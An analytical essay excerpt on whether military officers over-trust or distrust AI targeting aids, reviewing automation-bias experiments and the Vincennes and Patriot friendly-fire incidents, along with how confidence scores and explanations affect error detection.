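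This view conflicts with the reinforcement view over how much that check is worth once people depend on the software. Suppose an AI tool halves the share of wrong nominations from 10% to 5%, but three reviewers used to work independently and now the second and third both copy the first in half of all cases. With the miss rates from the earlier illustration, 0.10 × 0.008 = 0.08% of all nominations were wrong and missed by all three reviewers before the tool arrived. Afterwards the figure is 0.05 × 0.104 = 0.52%, so more wrong nominations get through even though the list has improved. With little enough copying, or a large enough improvement in the list, the supporters would be right.

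### The questions that divide the views

Six questions separate these accounts, and more than one account may turn out to be partly right.

- **Do officers defer to the software?** Errors can spread from machine to person only if officers accept enough wrong outputs. If they reject good outputs more often, distrust is the larger problem. The answer may change with the stakes and the time available.
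- **Do displays and explanations help people see an error?** If distrust is the main problem, explanations should help officers accept good advice. They would do harm if they made wrong advice look better supported.
- **Do teams correct mistakes?** Cooper's confidence in human control depends on people catching what the software gets wrong.
- **Does framing matter?** If old data explains most failures, two staffs with the same records should reach similar conclusions however they word their questions. The reinforcement view predicts the opposite.
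- **What do the incidents show?** An old record proves that the data was bad. To show that software helped the error along, investigators would need evidence that reviewers checked less because of what it displayed or left out.
- **Can anyone stop an error from spreading?** If updating records and hiring more analysts removed most errors, the software was probably incidental. If errors kept getting through until reviewers had evidence that the software had not supplied, that would support the reinforcement view.

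## Whether officers defer to the machine

Psychologists first measured deference to computers with flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges for changes. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to respond. The gauges were always right, and the computer was very reliable but sometimes failed. When it failed to report a change, students who had the computer missed the change about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

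Everyone had the same gauges, so the computer caused the difference in missed changes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found that people neglect to check automated systems mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone does not correct it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes a weaker form of automation bias, in which people monitor a system less than they should, and a stronger form, in which they favour its recommendation despite contradictory evidence. The analyst at Depot 14 showed the weaker form when she confirmed the launchers without opening the older pictures. If she had noticed a crane's arm and still confirmed them, she would have shown the stronger form. An experiment that puts all the evidence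 on one screen can reveal the stronger form, but it gives people little opportunity to show the weaker one.

### A plane-spotting test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested deference in a military task by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults. The study later appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*.

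Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, without a time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer.

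The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. In a control condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to trust it too much, and those who know a lot to have a better sense of when to use it. The results followed this pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice, while over-reliance appeared among people with a little more background and levelled off among those with the most. Trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how the adviser's testing was described also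 affected the answers.

The survey included too few real experts to test the expert end of the curve well. Kahn and colleagues note that only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, although the measure of background also counted familiarity and practical experience. If the curve holds for soldiers, those who have recently learned what the software can do are most at risk. Maven's official user count roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so many of its users may be in that group.

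Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by pointing out that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and the task requires no knowledge of high-level policy. Such personnel would still have training that the public lacks, so the researchers next gave the test to future officers.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets in a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

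The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more wary of it. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, whereas among the public those who agreed led by 26.6 points. Cadets worried more about AI's dangers, but they also found it more exciting and saw more uses for it.

Cadets changed their first answer a little over half as often as the public did (14% against 23% in the paper's summary table, and 6.5% against 11.6% in its comparison of conditions). In that comparison, cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. They switched almost as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an algorithm (6.5%). Among the public, neither the kind of adviser nor its testing made a significant difference.

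To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public.

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals appear to include trials where the algorithm was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

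Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because they counted a trial as aversion if the algorithm was right and the participant did not switch answers. This would seem to include participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

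The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. The cadets kept their answers in 229 trials with correct advice. They had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, so most of those 229 answers were probably right from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore gives a useful estimate of how often cadets followed bad advice, but a poor estimate of how often they rejected good advice.

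The comparison with the public is also problematic because the young people in that sample got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from anyone who might know more. The gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but this adjustment may not fully account for the difference between knowing an answer and guessing it.

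The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people first used AI chatbots between those years. The researchers argue that this matters little because the task had not changed. They attribute the difference between the groups to West Point's training only tentatively, because they did not test that explanation. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

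### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, is about approving strikes. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprinted, they found algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage.

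*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the same pattern in a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. This preference was especially clear when many civilians might be harmed. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

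Both descriptions probably refer to the same experiments, so they should not count as two independent findings. Neither gives the size of the gap between human and AI sources. On the web page for their project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler describe their method as an experimental survey in which military personnel assess intelligence in simulated scenarios.

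The finding seriously challenges the assumption that officers trust a machine because it looks objective. The researchers measured aversion by comparing approval of strikes based on AI information with approval of those based on human information. This shows which source people preferred, but not whether they approved the right strikes.

For example, suppose only 60% of nominations from each source are sound, and officers approve 80% of those from human analysts and 70% of those from the AI system. The officers are averse to AI in the study's sense, but they approve more of its nominations than are sound. If the AI system were less accurate than the analysts, as Maven was in the 2024 figures, approving a smaller share of its nominations would be good judgement.

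According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, says that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike.

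Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the AI system's information was. Shereshevsky warns that his is a single study with clear limitations, and calls for research into what raises or lowers reliance on AI.

### Labels that trainee officers ignored

An Australian experiment found neither deference to the machine nor a preference for human advice. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the operator of a remotely controlled gun protecting a patrol. They watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached the patrol, and had to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after a positive identification of hostile intent.

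The researchers varied what the stranger carried, such as a rifle or a camera, and aspects of the stranger's appearance. Some clips also had boxes and labels like those of an object-recognition program, and the labels could be right or wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. Trainees decided correctly about as often with right labels as with wrong ones or none. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. For one series of clips, the researchers' estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle and only about 29% when he had a camera. These figures are for the clearer footage, averaged over clothing and labels, and assume the researchers used a standard logit model (a common way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome).

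Trainees therefore had plenty of room to improve in that series, and a correct label could have helped them. In the other series, they were already right more than 90% of the time in the clearer footage, so labels could not have raised their scores much.

The study had 81 participants, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. The estimated benefit of a correct label was positive in some statistical models and negative in another, with wide margins of error. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some trainees to ignore every label. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to trust their own eyes. The trainees could watch the stranger directly, whereas a commander who reads a summary of Depot 14 has seen neither the shed nor the satellite picture.

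### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured trust. Excessive or insufficient trust would appear differently in each of the three experiments with military participants.

| Experiment | Sign of too much trust | Sign of too little trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | Keeping one's answer when the AI is right |
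| *Black Box Warfare* | Approving more strikes on AI information than on human information | Approving fewer strikes on AI information |
| Dobos and colleagues | More wrong decisions with wrong labels | No improvement with correct labels |

An officer could show too much trust on one of these measures and too little on another. She might prefer a human analyst's report to a program's but still accept one wrong label in twelve.

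People may also respond differently to advice if they form an opinion before seeing it. In the aircraft test, participants first gave their own answer, and the researchers reminded them of it before asking for a final decision. People often stick to an answer they have already given, so this should reduce switching to both wrong and right advice. The analyst at Depot 14, however, saw the boxes as soon as she opened the image. A fair test of her situation would show half of the participants the advice first and ask the rest for their own answer first.

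The aircraft test imposed time pressure, but having seven or ten seconds to judge one picture is different from having a minute to review a nomination while forty more wait. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people neglect automated systems when they have other work. The cadets judged one aircraft at a time and the Australian trainees watched one clip at a time, so they may have resisted bad advice partly because they had nothing else to do.

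Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder aircraft rounds when they measured automation bias, because one of the three features was completely hidden in those rounds and participants couldn't check the recommendation. In a real campaign, a staff most wants help when images are hazy or records are incomplete. An officer who follows the software in those cases may be choosing sensibly, even if the decision turns out badly.

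Horowitz and Kahn cite Chong and colleagues (2022), who found that people's confidence in themselves affected whether they accepted an AI's decisions. People often blamed themselves for mistakes and kept relying on a system that performed poorly. Cadets who had just identified most of the practice aircraft correctly had good reason to trust their own judgement.

High stakes seem to make people more cautious about algorithms. The best military evidence for this is *Black Box Warfare*, which found stronger aversion to them in scenarios with high collateral damage. This does not show that danger always makes officers sceptical of machines, because nobody in these experiments could be killed by a launcher they had decided not to strike. A commander under missile attack might fear missing a real target more than striking a wrong one.

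Experience with a reliable system may increase deference the most. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The computer in the 1999 simulator study was very reliable, but the AI in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, and participants had only ten rounds to learn whether to trust it.

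### From a test to a long campaign

A survey lasting 12 minutes, the median time at West Point, can show how people respond to unfamiliar advice, but not what they do after a system has been right for three weeks. An officer may check every label on the first day of a war, find few mistakes, and check less each day afterwards. Distrust could also build, because people become more wary of a system after seeing it fail. A study of either process would have to follow the same staff over time and occasionally give them nominations that the researchers knew to be wrong.

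People may also behave differently because researchers are watching. Participants in a study of AI targeting can guess that the researchers want to see whether they think for themselves. During a campaign, superiors may instead be counting how many nominations a team clears. The participants in *Black Box Warfare* used a closer imitation of the real system than the cadets did, but a realistic screen does not reproduce fatigue, orders or a growing queue.

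Testimony from Gaza differs sharply from these results. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told the magazines +972 and Local Call that he spent about 20 seconds checking a proposed target and was little more than "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military replied that its analysts must investigate suggestions independently and get an authorised officer's approval.

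The testimony and the experiments could both be accurate. An officer may distrust a program in private but approve its nominations because his superiors expect him to. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of seconds-long checks are probably wrong, and attribute what happened to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. More generally, they argue that if an army's procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in senior leaders' decisions, not the operator's psychology. Testing individual officers would not detect that fault, though the effect on the person under the strike is the same whether the reviewer believed the software or followed a rule to accept its output.

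Accidents in air defence show that an organisation's habits can affect whether crews defer to a machine, and that wrongly distrusting one can be deadly. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped to cause them. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

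Even officers who strongly prefer human sources could approve many more targets if an AI system nominated enough of them. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that software can weaken restraint by producing more lawful targets than an army could previously find. To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If wary officers approved only one in ten of the AI system's targets, they would still approve about 1,825 a year, more than 18 times as many as the human-led process could supply.

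### When the pair does worse than one of its members

People who resist bad advice may still use good advice poorly. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. It was largest in tasks that required a decision, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

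People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

The hypothetical analyst and program from the discussion of distrust show how this can happen. The analyst is right 84% of the time, the improved program is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them is right in 1 − 0.16 × 0.10 = 98.4% of cases, so an analyst who always knew which answer to choose would do far better than the program alone. They agree on the right answer in 0.84 × 0.90 = 75.6% of cases and disagree in 22.8%. If she chooses at random when they disagree, she is right in half of those cases, and the pair reaches 75.6% + 11.4% = 87%, which is better than her 84% but worse than the program's 90%.

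The program is right in 63% of disagreements, so she must choose correctly in more than 63% of them to beat it. With the old program, which was right only 60% of the time, she would need to choose correctly in more than 78% of disagreements to beat her own score. Always trusting herself would get her to 78%, so any skill at spotting the program's good answers would put the pair ahead.

The meta-analysis covers studies of many civilian tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the AI models that military staffs now use. Its results cannot be used to predict how well a targeting team would perform, and armed forces also have legal and moral reasons to keep a person in the decision. But the results are reason to doubt that a capable officer and a capable program will automatically make a better team. The officer has to recognise which of the program's answers are wrong, and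 trusting or distrusting the program in general does not help her do that.

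## Whether displays and explanations help people see an error

An officer needs evidence to tell a program's wrong answers from its right ones. In a command post, that evidence is usually what she sees on her screen and what colleagues report from theirs. Two air-defence disasters from before modern AI left unusually good records of how crews used such evidence.

### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

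On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them, recorded its data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the data with what the crew remembered. The table draws on their findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

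| Time | Recorded altitude | Distance | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet | 47 miles | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet | 34 miles | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet | 29 miles | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer says it may be a commercial flight |
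| 06:52 | 10,000 feet | 20 miles | Captain Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet | 16 miles | The altitude reports reaching Rogers are still correct |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet | 12 miles | Rogers has heard that the aircraft is descending, and turns the firing key |

The first missile hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, when the airliner was at 13,500 feet and still climbing. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats throughout these minutes. One of its guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

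The report that the airliner was an F-14 began with equipment that was easy to misread. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner answered throughout in a mode that civilian and military aircraft share, but the operator responsible for identification also saw a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield the Iranian military also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved across his screen, but the area his equipment queried stayed over the airfield until he moved it by hand. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code.

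Aegis never attached that code to the airliner's record. The operator announced it over the intercom anyway, and a colleague added an F-14 tag to the large screens that the captain and his advisers shared. Those screens could not show altitude as it changed, so an officer had to read a small text display on a console to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens therefore displayed the crew's mistake without the reading that would have contradicted the later reports of a descent.

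Those reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who passed data about aircraft to the command team. Shortly before Rogers fired, the coordinator began calling out falling altitudes whenever there was a gap on the crowded intercom, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the same figures in front of him but passed the reports on without checking them. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and normally left reading the consoles to operators with more training.

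Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had only heard it from the coordinator, then what seemed to Rogers like four reports was a single mistaken one.

### Scenario fulfillment and other explanations

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's account differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit a story they already believe. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the Stark, the year before. Once the coordinator was sure he was tracking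 an F-14, he may have reported a dive because he expected one.

This diagnosis goes further than ordinary confirmation bias, because his screen contradicted him and he was not choosing among ambiguous evidence. Specialists made the diagnosis after the event, and they reached Bahrain when the formal hearing had already closed.

Fogarty's report also offers simpler explanations. The coordinator may have confused the columns for distance and altitude, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. As the final minute began, the airliner was 12 miles away and a little above 12,000 feet, so he could have counted twelve, eleven, ten in miles while everyone else understood thousands of feet. If either happened, a clearer display or stricter rules for spoken reports might have prevented the error without changing anyone's expectations.

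Several crew members firmly remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through roughly that height about half a minute after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea.

A change of track number may also have confused someone. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474. The USS Sides, a US frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the ships' systems correctly adopted that number. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a different aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. An operator on the Vincennes then called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 380.

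The similar speeds suggest a possible link, but the investigators did not make it. They found that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131 and concluded that no crossover between tracks had occurred. Someone could still have used the old number from memory. The tapes could not show what the captain and his two senior officers had called up on their own consoles, so whether this happened remains unknown.

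### Equipment that worked and a display that didn't help

Fogarty judged that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Crowe agreed that the system had performed properly, but asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted the Navy to separate crucial information from the rest, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. These judgements are compatible because a system can meet its specification and still make an important fact hard to find.

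The senior officers disagreed about whether a better display would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this report alone had decided the outcome, because the aircraft was approaching the ship, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack whether it was climbing or descending. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated it as a possible enemy.

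Crowe's argument limits how much the altitude display could have helped, but it does not account for how the evidence accumulated. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles, so he was still open to persuasion. An arrow pointing upwards would have given him a reason to doubt the people shouting that the aircraft was diving, though it would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian.

The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew made their own identification and overlooked data that fitted it badly, rather than rejecting a correct identification by the machine.

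The Sides offers an informal comparison. Its captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat to his ship, partly because of its course and its lack of radar signals. Some of his crew thought it was a commercial flight. He had also heard the Vincennes report an F-14, so hearing the label was not enough to make everyone repeat the mistake. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so the difference cannot be credited to the crew or its displays.

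The false altitude spread beyond the ship. The Vincennes sent a written report that its target had been descending through 7,800 feet, and Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted them. The account was corrected only with the tapes, which did not depend on anyone's recollection.

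### Patriot crews and a classification they trusted

US Army Patriot crews made a different kind of mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those that threaten it or the area it protects. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Of the 11 US Patriot engagements in that campaign, nine were against enemy missiles and two were against these aircraft.

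Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the British inquiry into the Tornado had found several causes. The aircraft's IFF transponder had failed, the programmers had set wide criteria for what counted as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement gave friendly aircraft too little protection. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the transponder had probably lost power but appeared to the crew to be working normally, so they had no visible sign that their aircraft had become unidentifiable. The people on the ground received no transponder reply that would have contradicted the software.

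The accident summary from the UK Ministry of Defence also lists the battery's training, firing doctrine and autonomous operation. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its usual connection to higher headquarters, so its crew had fewer chances to hear that a friendly aircraft was approaching. It does not mean that the software fired without permission. Patriot had an automatic mode that could fire unless someone stopped it, and Army guidance from 2002 made that mode the default. However, Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

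That person had little time. According to a press account reposted by the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the missile hit. The crew had to decide before then, and a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has a strong reason not to wait. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

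Patriot's control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon is quick to read, but it doesn't show how closely the object resembled something else. To question the classification, an operator has to look up the object's speed, height and course and know which combinations would be suspicious.

The crews had not learned to do this. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track all aircraft had atrophied. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and nobody had included it in operator training. Crews practised fixed drills instead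 of difficult judgements, and the Army often assigned inexperienced people to key positions. A more detailed screen would have been of limited use to operators who did not know that the software could make this mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found that its displays, software and procedures were poorly matched to the conditions of the war in Iraq. The largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nine enemy missiles flew among about 41,000 friendly sorties.

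To see why that ratio matters, suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. An operator who knew that the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights would still be wrong to trust an alarm without checking it.

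Hawley's team warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. It says the weaknesses built up over years as the software took over more of the work and crews went from operating the system to supervising it. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new displays, software and training.

### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

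Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation. In both, people can identify each contact by hand, let the software identify contacts, or let it pick out threats while they decide whether to fire. Both can also fire without further human action, although a person can stop them. Kahn and colleagues' case study compares how the US Navy and Army chose to use these options.

The Army preferred the automatic mode and trained its crews to react quickly. The Navy relied more on people, with several sailors helping to identify each contact, and a 1991 Navy manual warned that IFF equipment could fail. But the same manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they received no proper IFF reply. Sailors therefore learned to doubt the equipment, but not necessarily to consider that an aircraft without a proper reply might be friendly.

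Both approaches led to deaths. The two accidents cannot show which was safer, because the services faced different threats and neither case study reports how often people or software prevented a mistake. But the same general advice can help one crew and harm another. Trusting the recorded data more might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, while a Patriot crew needed to trust the classification on its screen less. Both crews needed a quick way to check a label against the measurements behind it.

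The accidents also support the view that errors compound, but in different ways. With Patriot, a machine's wrong classification led people to approve an attack. On the Vincennes, an operator first linked a stray signal to the wrong aircraft, and the mistake then spread through the intercom and the shared screen. The software showed the F-14 tag to everyone in the room, but it had not made the identification.

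### The Navy's displays for decisions under stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its researchers studied how experienced officers judge an unknown aircraft and built a prototype display around those judgements. The display plotted an aircraft's recent movements, so an officer could see a climb or descent as a line and did not have to remember a series of numbers. Another part of the screen listed the evidence for and against possible explanations of what the aircraft was doing, so an officer who favoured "attacking fighter" would also see the facts that did not fit.

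Morrison, Kelly and Hutchins (1996), in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness*, tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced Navy officers. The teams handled demanding simulated scenarios in coastal waters, using their normal equipment either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

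These results support Crowe's belief that the arrangement of information affects a crew's decisions. The fall in clarifying questions is especially relevant because the Vincennes crew relied on a crowded intercom for facts that a screen could have shown. But eight teams is a small sample, and taking more defensive actions against real threats doesn't mean a crew will spare more innocent aircraft. A display could make a crew faster both to recognise attackers and to shoot at airliners. A test of the Vincennes error would also have to count how often crews fired on harmless aircraft that looked suspicious.

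The prototype mainly helped officers examine the evidence themselves. Modern AI programs are more likely to give an answer, perhaps with a confidence score or a reason.

### What a confidence score can do

A confidence score is meant to show users which answers to check more carefully. It works only if it is well calibrated, which means that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a vision model labels 100 vehicles, 80 with a score of 95% and 20 with a score of 55%, and both scores are accurate. About four labels in the first group and nine in the second will be wrong. If an analyst has time to check only 20 labels, she could check the 20 with the lower score, which would include about nine of the 13 errors. A random 20 would be expected to include fewer than three.

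A badly calibrated confidence score could direct an analyst's attention away from the errors. The Air Force's experimental targeting program was far less accurate than its confidence rating implied, so the rating would have encouraged analysts to skip the labels that most needed checking.

Even a useful confidence score may not improve the final decision. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone earned a high income, with help from an AI model. Seeing the model's confidence helped participants trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that a person also needs knowledge that can make up for the model's mistakes.

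A score of 55% might have made the analyst at Depot 14 look again, but she would still have needed an older picture, or some knowledge of the town's crane business, to identify the vehicles.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that reveal

An explanation is supposed to let the user check the basis for an answer. A program might highlight the part of an image that most affected its label, or give its reasons in a sentence. If the reasons are poor, the user should notice and reject the answer.

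*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people who work with an AI. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were, which left room for each to correct the other. Participants did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

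An average score can hide this effect. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. When a user rejects an answer, she gives the opposite one.

| Hypothetical condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
| Explanation that persuades | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |
| Explanation that reveals errors | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |

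The persuasive explanation raises the user's score by ten points, and someone who measured only accuracy would consider it a success. But she now catches four of the program's 20 errors, down from ten. Her score rose because the program is usually right and she agrees with it more often. If the same acceptance rates applied to a program that was right only half the time, the persuasive explanation would lower her score from 60 to 55.

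The Israeli finding that explanations reduced aversion to AI targeting information does not show that the explanations helped personnel spot errors. To test that, researchers would include recommendations they know to be wrong and report separately how often participants accept them.

Explanations can reveal errors when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when a maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. A person can check a marked route through a maze by following it, but highlighting on a truck may show only which part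 of the image influenced the model's answer, not whether the truck carries rockets or a crane.

The older results matter more now that language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. As in the 2021 study, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

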